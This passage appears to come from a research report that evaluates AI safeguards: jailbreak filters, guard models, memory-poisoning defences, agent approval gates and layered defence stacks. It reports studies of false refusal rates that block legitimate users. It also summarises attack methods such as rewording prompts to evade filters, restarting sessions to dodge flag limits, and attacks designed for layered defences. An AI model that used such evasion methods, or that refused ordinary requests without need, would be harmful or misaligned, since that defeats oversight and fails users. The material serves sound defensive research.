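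The main safety measure was unsafe acceptance, the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse. The harmful requests came from XSTest, a benchmark that also contains safe requests with sensitive words. Zhang and colleagues counted false refusals on those safe requests and on ordinary requests from Open Assistant, a collection of real users' queries. They also measured accuracy on maths, health, law and instruction-following tests, and counted the tokens (word fragments) that each defence made the model read and write.

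The results for one defence from each family on Qwen2-7B show how much the side effects vary.

| Defence on Qwen2-7B | Unsafe requests accepted | Safe XSTest requests fully refused | Ordinary requests fully refused | Maths accuracy | Time per request (no defence = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| PPL | 14.0% | 18.4% | 43.3% | 0.80 | 1.11 |
| LlamaGuard | 14.0% | 8.4% | 3.2% | 0.80 | 1.02 |
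| Self-Defend | 0.5% | 52.4% | 36.6% | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| SmoothLLM | 11.0% | 14.9% | 3.5% | 0.72 | 5.83 |

Self-Defend blocked almost every harmful request, but it made the models so much less useful that few customers would accept it. On Gemma, it let no harmful requests through but fully refused 53.2 percent of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 6.4 percent without a defence. On Mistral, it refused 80.8 percent of the safe prompts, and maths accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.01.

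The same defence did much better on Llama. Unsafe acceptance fell from 7.5 to 1.5 percent, full refusals of ordinary requests rose only from 1.6 to 4.4 percent, and maths accuracy stayed at 0.81, but accuracy on health questions dropped from 0.53 to 0.14. Because results differ this much between models, a developer can't use a test on someone else's model to determine where a safeguard falls on the frontier.

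Some defences made models less safe. Self-Paraphrase, which rewrites the request before the model answers, raised unsafe acceptance on Llama from 7.5 percent with no added defence to 31.5 percent, probably because the new wording kept the harmful intent but lost some warning signs. PriorityGoal, which tells the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness, was the best of the 11 defences on DeepSeek but raised unsafe acceptance on Llama to 25.6 percent.

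Zhang and colleagues recommend rule-based checks such as PPL as the safest default for general-purpose assistants because PPL hardly affects task accuracy, but their own results only weakly support this. PPL fully refused 42 to 45 percent of ordinary requests on every model and never lowered unsafe acceptance by more than 3.5 percentage points. On Qwen, LlamaGuard let through the same share of harmful requests as PPL and did at least as well on every other measure in the table.

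The safeguards varied just as widely in the tokens, time and energy they used. SmoothLLM raised the average number of tokens that Llama wrote from 504 to 3,016, and time and energy both rose about sixfold. LlamaGuard increased the number of tokens read from 67 to 789, but the time per request did not change. Models read many tokens at once and write them one at a time, so extra reading causes much less delay than extra writing, but developers who pay by the token still pay for it. Zhang and colleagues warn that the absolute figures depend on the hardware and software, and that readers should treat them as relative comparisons.

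The unsafe acceptance figures come from small samples. The percentages fit a set of 200 harmful prompts (the paper's text gives 250), so Self-Defend's 0.5 percent on Qwen is a single prompt. More importantly, the prompts were undisguised requests, so the results do not measure resistance to an adaptive attacker. This matters most for SmoothLLM, which appears slow and ineffective in the table but was designed to stop attacks that add strange strings of characters to a request.

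### The cost to traffic without attacks

False refusals matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and that Self-Defend performs on a developer's traffic as it did on Qwen. It would stop an extra 14.5 percent of harmful requests and refuse an extra 35 percent of legitimate ones, or about 2,400 legitimate requests for every additional harmful one it stopped.

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured the cost of safeguards on traffic that contained no attacks at all. The safeguards protect AI agents against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that an agent stores and later retrieves as fact. Bhowmik tested four:

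- Sanitisation searches each message for eight patterns typical of attacks, such as a mention of the system prompt.
- Provenance checking blocks messages that did not come from the user.
- Anomaly detection asks the agent's own model whether each message looks suspicious.
- A reranker asks the same model whether to trust each memory that the agent retrieves.

Bhowmik ran the agent without a defence, with each defence alone and with all four together. Each run used the first 150 turns of five long conversations and 255 questions about them, and Bhowmik repeated every run three times. The model, the memory system and the grading stayed the same throughout.

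Sanitisation and provenance checking added no tokens because they made no model calls. Anomaly detection added 1.5 percent to the agent's token use, and the reranker added 3.0 percent. All four together added 4.5 percent. These percentages depend on the workload, because anomaly detection runs once per message and the reranker runs ten times per question. If an agent answered many questions from a short conversation, the reranker would probably add relatively more tokens.

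None of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, but the margins of error ranged from 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points, so Bhowmik could have missed a loss of one or two points. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points with anomaly detection and with all four defences, but Bhowmik does not count this as a benefit. Blocking one message changes the memories that the agent forms afterwards, and accuracy can vary widely from one memory store to another. Accuracy on one conversation changed by 9 points under provenance checking, which never blocked anything.

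The agent also lost a good deal of information that the accuracy scores did not show. The reranker rejected only 2.2 percent of the memories it judged, but each question drew on ten memories, and 14.9 percent of questions lost at least one. An annotator who did not know how the agent had answered reviewed 50 of the rejections, and only 2 were justified according to the final labels. Of the other 48, 26 removed a memory that was relevant to the question, and in 3 of those cases a correct answer became wrong. The agent could usually manage without the missing memory in this test, but it might not in a task that requires every detail.

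The loss in task performance can be much larger when a detector often raises false alarms. Bhowmik cites an earlier benchmark, AgentDojo, in which a detector for prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material an agent reads) cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0 to 41.5 percent.

An earlier version of Bhowmik's study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but the agent had used one model with the reranker on and another with it off. Bhowmik later ran the model used with the reranker without any defence and found that the change of model accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points. The remaining 1.5 points were too few to distinguish from zero. Developers often test a safeguard at the same time as a new model, so they could easily make the same mistake.

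The study included no attacks, so it measured the drawbacks of the four defences but not their attack success rates. Provenance checking appeared to have no drawbacks partly because the conversations carried no record of where messages came from, which left the check nothing to act on. It could block a great deal in a system that reads web pages and emails.

### Scoring whole sessions

Tests on single requests don't capture how attackers persist or how a refusal halfway through a long task frustrates users. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) therefore score whole sessions in their paper *Gandalf the Red*. They work at the AI security company Lakera, which runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. Players must enter the password to reach the next level, so the game records which attacks worked without anyone having to judge them.

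For the study, Pfister and colleagues assigned players at random to different models and settings, and varied the order of the defences. In about five weeks of late 2024 they collected 279,675 prompts from 36,286 sessions. They measured security by the attacker failure rate, the share of attacking sessions in which no attack worked. For usefulness they took the session completion rate, the share of legitimate sessions in which the defence blocked nothing. The overall score is

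V = (1 − λ) × attacker failure rate + λ × session completion rate

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer gives to usefulness. Maximising this score is the same as setting a price of harm equal to (1 − λ)/λ, with cost measured in interrupted legitimate sessions. At a λ of 0.2 the price is 4, so the developer would accept 4 more interrupted sessions in every 100 to lower the share of successful attackers by 1 point. Like any weighted sum, the score would never select a portfolio such as M in the invented example of three safeguards.

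Even when a filter rarely makes errors on single requests, the chance of at least one error grows quickly over a session. If a filter wrongly blocks 2 percent of legitimate requests, and its errors are independent, it interrupts 18 percent of sessions with ten legitimate requests. A developer who compared that filter with another only on single requests could badly underestimate how many users it annoys.

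Pfister and colleagues also tested a rule that ends the session after a set number of flags. With the strongest combination of defences and a limit of three flags, the rule stopped 75 percent of the attacks that had got past every defence when each prompt was judged alone. It works because an attacker who finds a prompt that the filters miss has usually set them off several times in earlier attempts.

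The rule lowers the session completion rate, mainly for people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. The following example uses invented flag rates and assumes that flags are independent and that a ten-request session ends at the third flag. An attacker flagged on half of requests would lose 95 percent of sessions, a security researcher flagged on 30 percent would lose 62 percent, and an ordinary user flagged on 2 percent would lose about 0.1 percent. Pfister and colleagues measured usefulness on 60 handwritten prompts designed to trigger the defences wrongly, so their estimate of the loss is closer to the researcher's experience than to the ordinary user's.

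The 75 percent figure probably overstates how well the rule works. None of the game's levels ended a session after repeated flags, so players had no reason to limit their attempts. Attackers who knew about the limit could stop after two flags and open a new session, unless the developer also linked sessions to accounts and made new accounts hard to get.

A safeguard can make a model less useful without blocking requests. When Pfister and colleagues added defensive instructions to the system prompt, the text that sets up the model before a conversation, the model's answers to ordinary requests became shorter and changed in content. The session completion rate does not measure these changes, so a test of instructions or refusal training needs to compare the quality of the answers as well as count the refusals.

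Restricting what an application does was also effective. Players facing GPT-4o-mini solved an average of 1.50 levels when it was a general assistant and 1.01 when it only summarised text. The restriction costs little to run, but the developer gives up every other use of the model.

Pfister and colleagues also sent the final prompt of each session to three different defences, and only 14.5 percent of these prompts were blocked by all three. The defences caught different attacks, which is a reason to test them together as well as individually. However, the password game is a narrow setting, and its players had little to lose by failing.

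### What counts as a successful attack

Even with the same attacks and defences, the measured attack success rate depends on how far an attack has to get before testers count it as a success. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* sorts 900 attack runs on AI agents by where each attack ended. In 50.1 percent of runs, the model refused or did only the harmless part of the task. In 13.8 percent, it began the harmful action and then stopped on its own. In 9.1 percent, it went through with the whole action, but the agent framework blocked it. The remaining 27.0 percent achieved the attacker's aim.

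Attack success is 49.9 percent if any harmful step counts, 36.1 percent if the model has to attempt the whole action, and 27.0 percent if the attack has to take effect. None of these figures is typical of real attacks, because the attack was designed to produce a spread of outcomes. But a developer that compared one safeguard's figure under the loosest definition with another's under the strictest could easily rank the two safeguards in the wrong order.

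The earlier case in which the model's own defences always failed but no attack took effect was kimi-k2.7-code in the openclaw framework. The same attack on the same model succeeded in every run in the Claude Code framework and in 35 percent of runs in hermes. Better refusal training would have no value in openclaw if judged by the rate of completed attacks, which is already zero, but it would look urgent if judged by how often the model's own defences failed.

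The frontier should use completed attacks, but the other figures show how much depends on one layer. Relying on openclaw's block alone would be risky. Zero successful attacks in 20 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16 percent. Models often responded to a block by trying another way to reach the same end, so a block is reliable only if it covers every route. The attacks also followed fixed scripts, and an attacker who could adapt might find a gap.

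### Sending only suspicious cases to the costly check

Developers can reduce the cost of checking requests with a cascade, which runs a cheap check on every request and an expensive one only on those the first check flags as suspicious. Suppose the cheap check costs 1 unit per request, the expensive check costs 50, and the cheap check flags 5 percent of requests. The average cost per request is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units, or 7 percent of the cost of running the expensive check on everything. If the cheap check flagged 20 percent, the average would rise to 11 units.

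A cascade can also reduce false refusals, because it refuses a legitimate request only if both checks wrongly flag it. If nearly all the flagged requests are legitimate and the costly check wrongly blocks 2 percent of those, the cascade refuses about 0.1 percent of legitimate traffic. But attacks that the cheap check misses never reach the costly one, so an adaptive attacker needs to get past only the cheap check. If the cheap check flags 90 percent of attacks and the costly one confirms 95 percent of those, the cascade stops 85.5 percent, and improving the costly check could raise that to at most 90 percent.

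In *Circuits of LLM Classifiers*, Khalaf, Vithana and colleagues (2026) look for the best way to arrange such checks. A cascade runs its classifiers in a fixed order, a router picks one classifier for each prompt, and majority voting takes the most common answer from several. Khalaf and colleagues treat all three as special cases of a circuit, which can choose the next classifier, or stop, based on the prompt and the answers so far.

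Their method minimises the error rate plus the cost multiplied by a weight, λ. At each stage, it compares stopping with getting another classifier's answer. It uses dynamic programming, working backwards from the point at which every classifier has answered, so the value of each check includes the value of the choices it leads to.

In an invented example, one check remains. It is right 90 percent of the time, whether the prompt is harmful or safe, and its weighted cost is 0.05. If the evidence so far gives a 30 percent chance that the prompt is harmful, stopping there means calling it safe and being wrong 30 percent of the time. Running the check lowers the error rate to 10 percent. Adding its cost gives a total of 0.15, which is less than 0.30, so the check is worth running. If the chance of harm is only 5 percent, even a warning from the check would raise it to just 32 percent. The best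 guess would still be "safe", so the check would add cost without changing the decision.

The method counts a missed attack and a false refusal as equally bad, which is a problem for safety because a developer might well want to investigate a prompt with a 32 percent chance of serious harm. Giving missed attacks more weight would make the extra check worthwhile more often. The method could handle unequal weights, but Khalaf and colleagues report results only for plain accuracy.

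In practice, the method has to estimate how likely each prompt is to be harmful and how each classifier will respond. Khalaf and colleagues trained a small neural network on labelled examples to make these estimates. Training took one to three minutes. They tested the circuits on seven tasks, including BeaverTails, a dataset for classifying unsafe content. At nearly every budget, the circuits were more accurate than any single classifier and the routers and cascades tested.

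Much of the saving came from easy prompts. On prompts that every classifier call got right, the circuits used 38 to 86 percent fewer calls than majority voting and stayed within 1.3 percentage points of its accuracy. On BeaverTails, the cheapest model gave the most information per unit of cost, so the circuits used it for most prompts and added the expensive models only at the highest budgets.

A developer may not need many classifiers. In the four tasks for which Khalaf and colleagues report the comparison, two or three well-chosen classifiers did as well as the full set. An accurate classifier that duplicates the others can add less than a weaker one that makes different mistakes. Smaller sets also keep the calculation manageable, because the number of possible states triples with each added classifier, from 27 for three to 59,049 for ten.

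All of these gains are averages over a fixed set of prompts, but attackers choose their prompts deliberately. Khalaf and colleagues prove that for a single prompt on which at least one classifier does better than guessing, the error falls exponentially as spending rises. But the average error falls far more slowly if every classifier is close to guessing on enough of the prompts. An attacker would look for those prompts, and could also look for wording that seems so harmless that the circuit stops without consulting any classifier, which it does for some prompts to save money.

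### Using the results in a frontier

These tests are most useful for estimating the costs that arise with each request. A developer can multiply its own computing cost per request by the ratios in the tests. A defence like SmoothLLM would add nearly five times the original cost, and the memory reranker would add about 3 percent. The ratios will differ on other hardware, but the gap is so large that SmoothLLM would probably still cost more.

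False refusal rates transfer less well, because they depend on both the model and the mix of requests. Suppose 5 percent of a developer's legitimate requests resemble the safe XSTest prompts and the rest resemble Open Assistant prompts. Self-Defend would fully refuse about 37 percent of all legitimate requests on Qwen and 5 percent on Llama. The developer can measure its own rates fairly cheaply by running the safeguard on a sample of past traffic without acting on its decisions.

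None of these studies includes staff costs. If a service with a million requests a day sent 0.1 percent of them to human reviewers, and each review took five minutes, the developer would need more than 80 hours of review every day. Token counts leave out that work, as well as the work of handling complaints and updating filters after new attacks. The studies also did not test account bans or further training of the model, so they provide no figures for two of the three safeguards in the invented example.

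The attack success rates are the figures least likely to hold in other settings. Gandalf's players adapted to the defences, but they were trying to get a password in a game, and the other attack tests used fixed prompts or scripts. A developer could reasonably use benchmarks to discard safeguards that are slow, refuse too much or fail even against plain requests, then pay skilled testers to attack the few that remain.

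## Experiments on safeguards used together

Tests of single safeguards can't show how much protection several give together, because they may miss the same attacks or interfere with each other. Researchers published several experiments on combined safeguards in 2026. Most used small models, simulated systems or fixed lists of cases, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong with a frontier than of its exact shape.

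### Correlated failure in the worked example

Suppose that two safeguards check the same attack. A share p₁ of attacks gets past one safeguard, and a share p₂ gets past the other. The share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two safeguards' failures. It is positive when the safeguards tend to miss the same attacks and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses. It is zero when getting past one safeguard makes an attack no more or less likely to get past the other. The square root reflects how much each safeguard's result varies from one attack to the next. Multiplying the two rates gives only p₁p₂, so a developer who does this assumes that ρ is 0.

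In the invented example, refusal training (T) lets through 0.5 of the attacks that reach it, and the filter (F) lets through 0.2. If the correlation between their failures is 0.4, the share that gets past both is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18. Since 0.80 of attacks succeed with no safeguards, 0.80 × 0.18 = 0.144 succeed against T+F, compared with 0.08 if the failures are independent.

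A correlation of 0.4 is high for this pair, because the maximum possible is 0.5. At 0.4, 90 percent of the attacks that beat the filter also beat the refusal training, compared with 50 percent at zero correlation. At 0.5, every attack that beat the filter would also beat the refusal training, so adding refusal training to the filter would stop no more attacks.

Suppose also that the filter and monitoring (M) have a correlation of only 0.1. The attack success rate for F+M then rises from 0.064 to 0.080.

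| Portfolio (all figures invented) | Cost | Attack success, independent failures | Attack success, correlated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 5 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| T+F | 8 | 0.08 | 0.144 |
| F+M | 9 | 0.064 | 0.080 |
| T+F+M | 12 | 0.032 | 0.064 to 0.080 |

When failures were independent, T was a slightly better purchase than M for a developer that already had F. With these correlations, M is the better purchase, because the next unit of spending lowers attack success by 0.020 if it goes to M and by only 0.005 if it goes to T. At a price of harm of 60, cost plus expected harm is 13.8 for F+M, 14.6 for F alone and 16.6 for T+F. T+F was the best choice at that price when failures were independent, but with these correlations it isn't the best at any price of harm.

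Pairwise correlations don't determine attack success against all three safeguards together. Of the attacks that beat the filter, 90 percent also beat the refusal training and about 50 percent beat monitoring. The share that beats both could be anything from 40 to 50 percent, so attack success for T+F+M is between 0.064 and 0.080. Knowing that T and M were uncorrelated would not narrow this range, so the developer would have to test all three together. Even 0.064 is above the limit of 0.05, which the three safeguards met when their failures were independent.

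### Measuring the overlap between safeguards

Much of the advice to use several layers assumes that different mechanisms make different mistakes. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* describes an attempt to test this with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that the model finds improbable
- a check for unusual sequences of characters and word fragments
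- a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to classify prompts and answers as safe or unsafe
- two probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer
- a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse
- a voting method, which answers several altered copies of a request and goes with the majority.

All seven are deployment-level safeguards, because none changes the model's weights. The researchers used 100 harmful requests and an automated attacker that had information on which safeguard it faced. They ran every attack three times from different random starting points.

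They distinguish three quantities that people often confuse:

- **Shared vulnerability** is the tendency of the same harmful requests to get past two safeguards when the attacker writes a separate prompt for each one.
- **Shared failure** is the tendency of a single prompt to get past both safeguards. This is the quantity in the formula.
- **The assembled result** is the attacker's success rate against the whole stack.

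Safeguards can have high shared vulnerability but low shared failure. An attacker might get the same harmful request past a likelihood filter with one prompt and past a guard model with another, even though neither prompt would get past both. If this happened with many requests, shared vulnerability would be high and shared failure low. Testing each safeguard separately measures only shared vulnerability, but a developer needs to know how the safeguards perform together.

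The researchers found correlations in shared vulnerability of 0.49 to 0.65 for the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, which suggests that the safeguards share many weaknesses. But they also ran the same attack repeatedly against Vicuna with no safeguards, and the results had an average correlation of 0.620 across three comparisons, which ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. Only 5 of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded that average, none by more than 0.026.

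Most of the correlation came from differences between the requests, since Vicuna complies with some harmful requests much more readily than others. Adjusting for these differences lowered the average correlation among the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that any particular pair of safeguards shares a special weakness, but it also doesn't show that the safeguards fail independently.

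A developer deciding which safeguards to buy might not care why two of them fail on the same requests, because a request that gets past both does the same harm whatever the reason. The reason matters more when the developer is considering replacing one. If some requests are easy to get past safeguards in general, a replacement that works differently may fail on them too, and further training of the model may do more good.

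Shared failure was also easy to misread. When the researchers gave the safeguards the same 800 attack prompts, the likelihood filter and the early probe had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts. With four of the seven safeguards, Vicuna answered at least 770 of the prompts the same way it did without protection, while the guard model blocked 786. The researchers recommend running the same prompts against the unprotected model, which would reveal a safeguard that does nothing.

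This kind of measurement works poorly for strong safeguards, because a correlation can't be estimated from very few failures. On Llama-2-7B, which refuses more readily than Vicuna, the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests. The three control correlations were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, too unstable to use as a baseline. Both models are also small and old, so a developer of a current model can learn very little from the exact correlations. The experiment has no figures for refusal training or account monitoring, and a developer could not use it to fill in the correlations in the invented example.

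### Different methods and different evidence

Differences in how safeguards work can matter a great deal. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five approval gates, which check each action an AI agent proposes before the agent can carry it out. One gate was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the action's text, and the other four were language models acting as judges. Yang ran them on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a gate should block.

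The rules missed 13.4 percent of the 560 dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5 percent. If their failures were independent, both would have missed 1.4 percent of the actions, close to the measured 1.3 percent. Two judges that each missed 10.5 percent had far more failures in common. Both missed 5.2 percent of the actions, compared with the 1.1 percent expected if their failures were independent. By the formula, the correlation between their failures was about 0.43.

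Yang also expresses overlap as the number of independent layers that would give the same protection. This number is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. For the two judges, it is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. When Yang counted any action that a gate failed to stop as a miss, pairs of judges equaled 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and the rules combined with one judge equaled 1.9 to 2.1.

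Using judges from different companies made little difference. An OpenAI model paired with a DeepSeek model was equivalent to only 1.26 layers. A developer that pays two suppliers for similar products may therefore not get independent checks.

The evidence that rules and judges fail independently is weaker than it looks, even though their joint miss rate almost equals the product of their separate miss rates. Only 7 actions got past both the rules and the judge, and Yang's statistical test could not establish independence. On a set of risky commands from another research team, every gate missed most cases, and the misses shared by rules and judges were about halfway between the number expected under independence and complete overlap. Yang also developed the rules and tuned them on one of the three collections of actions. No attacker adapted to the gates in any of these tests, and one who knew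 the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

All of Yang's gates read the same text. In *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at whether it helps to give a second checker different evidence. In their example, an agent wants to change a database's structure. The change needs approval, which someone has just withdrawn, but the agent's copy of the records still shows the approval as valid. A second model that reads the same out-of-date copy will make the same mistake, however different the model is.

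Zheng and colleagues created 2,880 scenarios from 48 types of task, with faults such as out-of-date records and partly completed updates. They always used two checks and blocked an action unless both approved it. They varied whether the second check used a different model and whether it read an independent data source.

| Second check | Unsafe proposals that both checks approved |
|---|---|
| Same model, same source | 74.2% |
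| Different model, same source | 62.9% |
| Same model, independent source | 33.3% |
| Different model, independent source | 22.9% |

Changing the source lowered the approval rate for unsafe proposals by 40.9 percentage points, while changing the model lowered it by 11.3. The advantage of changing the source was largest when the shared records were out of date. In that case, two different models approved 81.7 percent of unsafe proposals when they read the same source, but 7.3 percent when one of them read an independent source. When every source was unreliable, even two models with separate sources approved 41.4 percent.

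An independent source helps only if the checker can interpret it. Zheng and colleagues ran an outside test with questions about financial tables, and the benefit disappeared. One small model rejected every answer. The other approved 20 percent of unsafe answers when given the correct independent table and 17 percent when given the corrupted one.

Their faults were accidental, whereas an attacker might be able to corrupt both sources. Even so, the result suggests choosing a next safeguard that uses more than the wording of a request. Monitoring based on account history or payment records may share fewer failures with an input filter than a second input filter would, because it uses information that isn't in the prompt. None of these experiments tested that combination.

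### What another layer adds

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested safeguards together and found that some layers can add little. The results reported here are for Vicuna and the main attacker. The paper measured false refusals on 100 harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones.

| Safeguards | Attack success | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Guard model alone | 0.030 | 0.26 |
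| The other six together | 0.573 | 0.82 |
| All seven | 0.023 | 0.83 |

Adding the other six safeguards to the guard model reduced successful attacks from 9 to 7 out of 300, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also raised the share of legitimate requests refused from 26% to 83%. A developer who had only these figures would buy the guard model and none of the other six.

Separate tests predicted both numbers poorly. For the stack without the guard model, the researchers counted the harmful requests on which all six safeguards had failed when attacked one at a time. This predicted an attack success rate of 0.473, but the assembled stack's rate was 0.573. The best single safeguard's rate was 0.647, so the stack improved on it by less than half as much as predicted. Multiplying the six success rates would have given an even lower prediction, about 0.14, because each rate already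 includes Vicuna's own refusals and multiplying counts them six times.

The researchers attribute the gap between 0.473 and 0.573 to interactions among the safeguards, but luck in the attacks may explain much of it. Two runs against Vicuna without safeguards each succeed on about 0.74 of the requests, with a correlation of 0.62, so by the formula both succeed on about 0.67. The researchers' method of counting would therefore predict a success rate of 0.67 for a model with no safeguards, which is 0.07 too low. They also attacked four pairs of safeguards and found similar gaps between prediction and result, from 0.067 to 0.087.

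None of the four pairs had a lower attack success rate than the better of its two safeguards alone. Luck doesn't affect this comparison in the same way. One pair's rate was 0.757, compared with 0.730 for its better safeguard, although a difference that small could be noise. In each case, the developer would have paid for a second safeguard that added no measurable protection.

Interactions between the safeguards better explain why the measured false refusal rate was 0.83 rather than the 0.60 that separate tests implied. The full stack refused 23 of the 100 requests that every safeguard had allowed when tested separately. The system prompt and the voting method both change how Vicuna answers, so together they can produce refusals that neither produces alone. On a separate set of 400 harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, the full stack refused all but 2.

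Yang's results show that a safeguard's own accuracy can also be a poor guide to what it adds. For each of the four possible groups of three judges, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three missed but an added safeguard caught. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 of these actions and the judge left out of each group caught 22, even though the rules missed slightly more dangerous actions on their own (13.9 percent, compared with an average of 13.3 percent for the judges).

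Improving a safeguard can likewise have no effect on the stack. Yang added rules for cloud systems, which lowered the rules' miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, but the new rules caught no action that any group of three judges had missed. The upgrade therefore has zero marginal return for a developer that already has the judges, although it would look worthwhile on a frontier for the rules alone.

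In these counts, an action is a miss if a gate sends it to a person for review instead of blocking it. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions this way. Its miss rate is 9.8 percent if nobody acts on the referrals and 1.4 percent if reviewers stop all the referred actions. With reliable reviewers, the rules would add 31 catches and a fourth judge would add 21. The developer therefore can't estimate what such a gate is worth without also deciding how many reviewers to employ.

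Testing the parts of a stack separately and then together can also show what each contributes. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) ran automated attacks on four simulated AI services and counted the findings, meaning observed cases of vulnerable behaviour. The service with no defences produced 40 findings. One with only a filter for known attack phrases produced 25, and one with only budget controls, which limited the length of answers, the choice of model and the rate of requests, produced 6. The service with a full stack, which combined both kinds of defence with a login requirement for tools and the removal of passwords from text, produced none.

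The count of 6, which makes the budget controls look much better than the filter, depends on how Maiorano ran the test. The attacks arrived in quick succession, so the rate limit rejected many of them, including jailbreaks that the budget controls could not recognise. When Maiorano sent a different set of prompts slowly enough to stay under the limit, the budget controls blocked none of them, so they would hardly hinder a patient attacker.

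Maiorano's findings are also counts of different kinds of failure, not attack success rates. The 6 findings that remained under the budget controls all involved tools that anyone could use without logging in, and only the full stack blocked that route. A developer can use the experiment to see which route a defence covers, but not to plot a point on a frontier for a real system, because the services tested were simple programs that repeated the prompt.

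### Choosing checks case by case

A developer can run different checks on different actions. Zheng and colleagues wrote 37 plans that combine checks in different ways, such as reading an independent source only after a cheaper check approves. A controller chooses a plan for each action using information available at the time, including the age of the data and the apparent health of each source.

The controller uses a version of the price of harm. For each situation, it adds each plan's cost to its estimated risk multiplied by a price, subtracts a credit for tasks the agent can complete safely without help, and picks the plan with the lowest total. Zheng and colleagues set the cost of checking the same source again at 1 unit, an exact check inside the target system at 2, an independent source at 3 and a human decision at 10. They assumed the human decision was always safe.

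| Method | Cost per task | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed safely without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 44.2% | 55.7% |
| One model, same source | 1.00 | 33.2% | 50.3% |
| One model asked three times, same source | 3.00 | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Two models, same source | 2.00 | 27.8% | 40.6% |
| One model, independent source | 3.00 | 16.5% | 45.6% |
| Controller with the budget of two models | 1.99 | 12.7% | 51.7% |
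| Controller with a 5% risk target | 4.96 | 1.9% | 38.2% |

Asking the same model three times tripled the cost of checking and did not improve safety. The controller did much better on a budget similar to that of the two-model vote. It reduced unsafe actions from 27.8 to 12.7 percent and let the agent complete more tasks, so it did better than the vote on every measure in the table.

The comparison with an independent source is harder to interpret because spending was unequal on the test data. The controller reduced unsafe actions from 16.5 to 5.7 percent, but it used 3.37 units per task instead of 3.00. Zheng and colleagues had matched the budgets on the training data, and the controller then passed more test cases to people than a budget of 3 units per task would cover.

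The controller was also tested with a limit on the share of tasks that could end in an unsafe action, first 5 percent and then 2 and 1 percent. With the 5 percent limit, 1.9 percent of test tasks ended in an unsafe action, and the controller sent 31.4 percent of tasks to a person. With the lower limits, it sent almost every task to a person, at a cost of about 10 units per task, because it had too little calibration data to show that any cheaper policy was safe enough.

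The amount of data needed rises quickly as the ceiling falls. Even if no unsafe action occurs, the upper confidence limit that Zheng and colleagues used falls below 5 percent only after about 73 independent cases, and below 1 percent after about 380. They calibrated on eight types of task, with 60 scenarios of each. Scenarios of the same type often fail together, so these 480 scenarios provide much less evidence than 480 independent cases would. A developer that wants a strict ceiling should therefore budget for collecting test cases.

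Even the best checks leave some risk, because the facts can change between the check and the action. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a working database. In 216 runs, the controller allowed unsafe actions in 4.2 percent and completed 68.5 percent of tasks safely. A rule inside the database that checked every condition at the moment of the change allowed no unsafe actions and completed 81.0 percent. The rule's true rate of unsafe actions could still be as high as 1.4 percent, but a developer who can write all the conditions into the target system should probably buy this kind of rule before more model-based checks.

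### When the attack or the fault changes

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the guard model was by far the best of the seven safeguards around Vicuna against the main attacker. That was not true against the second attacker, a language model that rewrote its prompts after reading Vicuna's replies.

Attack success against the guard model rose from 0.03 to 0.19 with this attacker, close to the 0.22 it achieved against unprotected Vicuna, so the guard model stopped few attacks that would otherwise have worked. With the system prompt that encourages refusal, by contrast, attack success was 0.75 for the main attacker, about the same as with no safeguard, but only 0.07 for the second.

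| Safeguard on Vicuna | Main attacker | Second attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| System prompt encouraging refusal | 0.75 | 0.07 |

The ranking of the safeguards depends on the attacker. A developer expecting the main attacker would buy the guard model and reject the system prompt, while a developer expecting the second would do the reverse. If either might appear, testing against only one could lead the developer to spend money on the wrong layer. The two attackers had different budgets, so the columns don't show which attack method is stronger.

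Simple rewording can defeat a filter. Maiorano used a language model to write five new versions of each of 60 attack prompts, then sent them slowly enough to avoid the rate limit. The share of attacks that the phrase filter blocked fell from 20 to 5 percent for jailbreaks and from 25 percent to zero for attempts to extract the system prompt. The samples were small, with only 20 original jailbreaks and 8 original extraction prompts.

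The full stack did no better than the filter alone in this test. It blocked 10 percent of all the original prompts and 2 percent of the reworded ones, even though it had produced no findings in the earlier attacks. Its other defences either protected different parts of the service or edited answers without refusing the request. Replacing the simulated service with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did not change the block rates. Maiorano did not test Gemini without the filter, so the model's own refusals can't be distinguished from the filter's blocks in that result.

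Attackers can also plan for a layered defence from the start. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* and achieved a 71 percent success rate on a set of catastrophic-risk requests. Conventional attacks using the same requests had never got past the same combination of safeguards.

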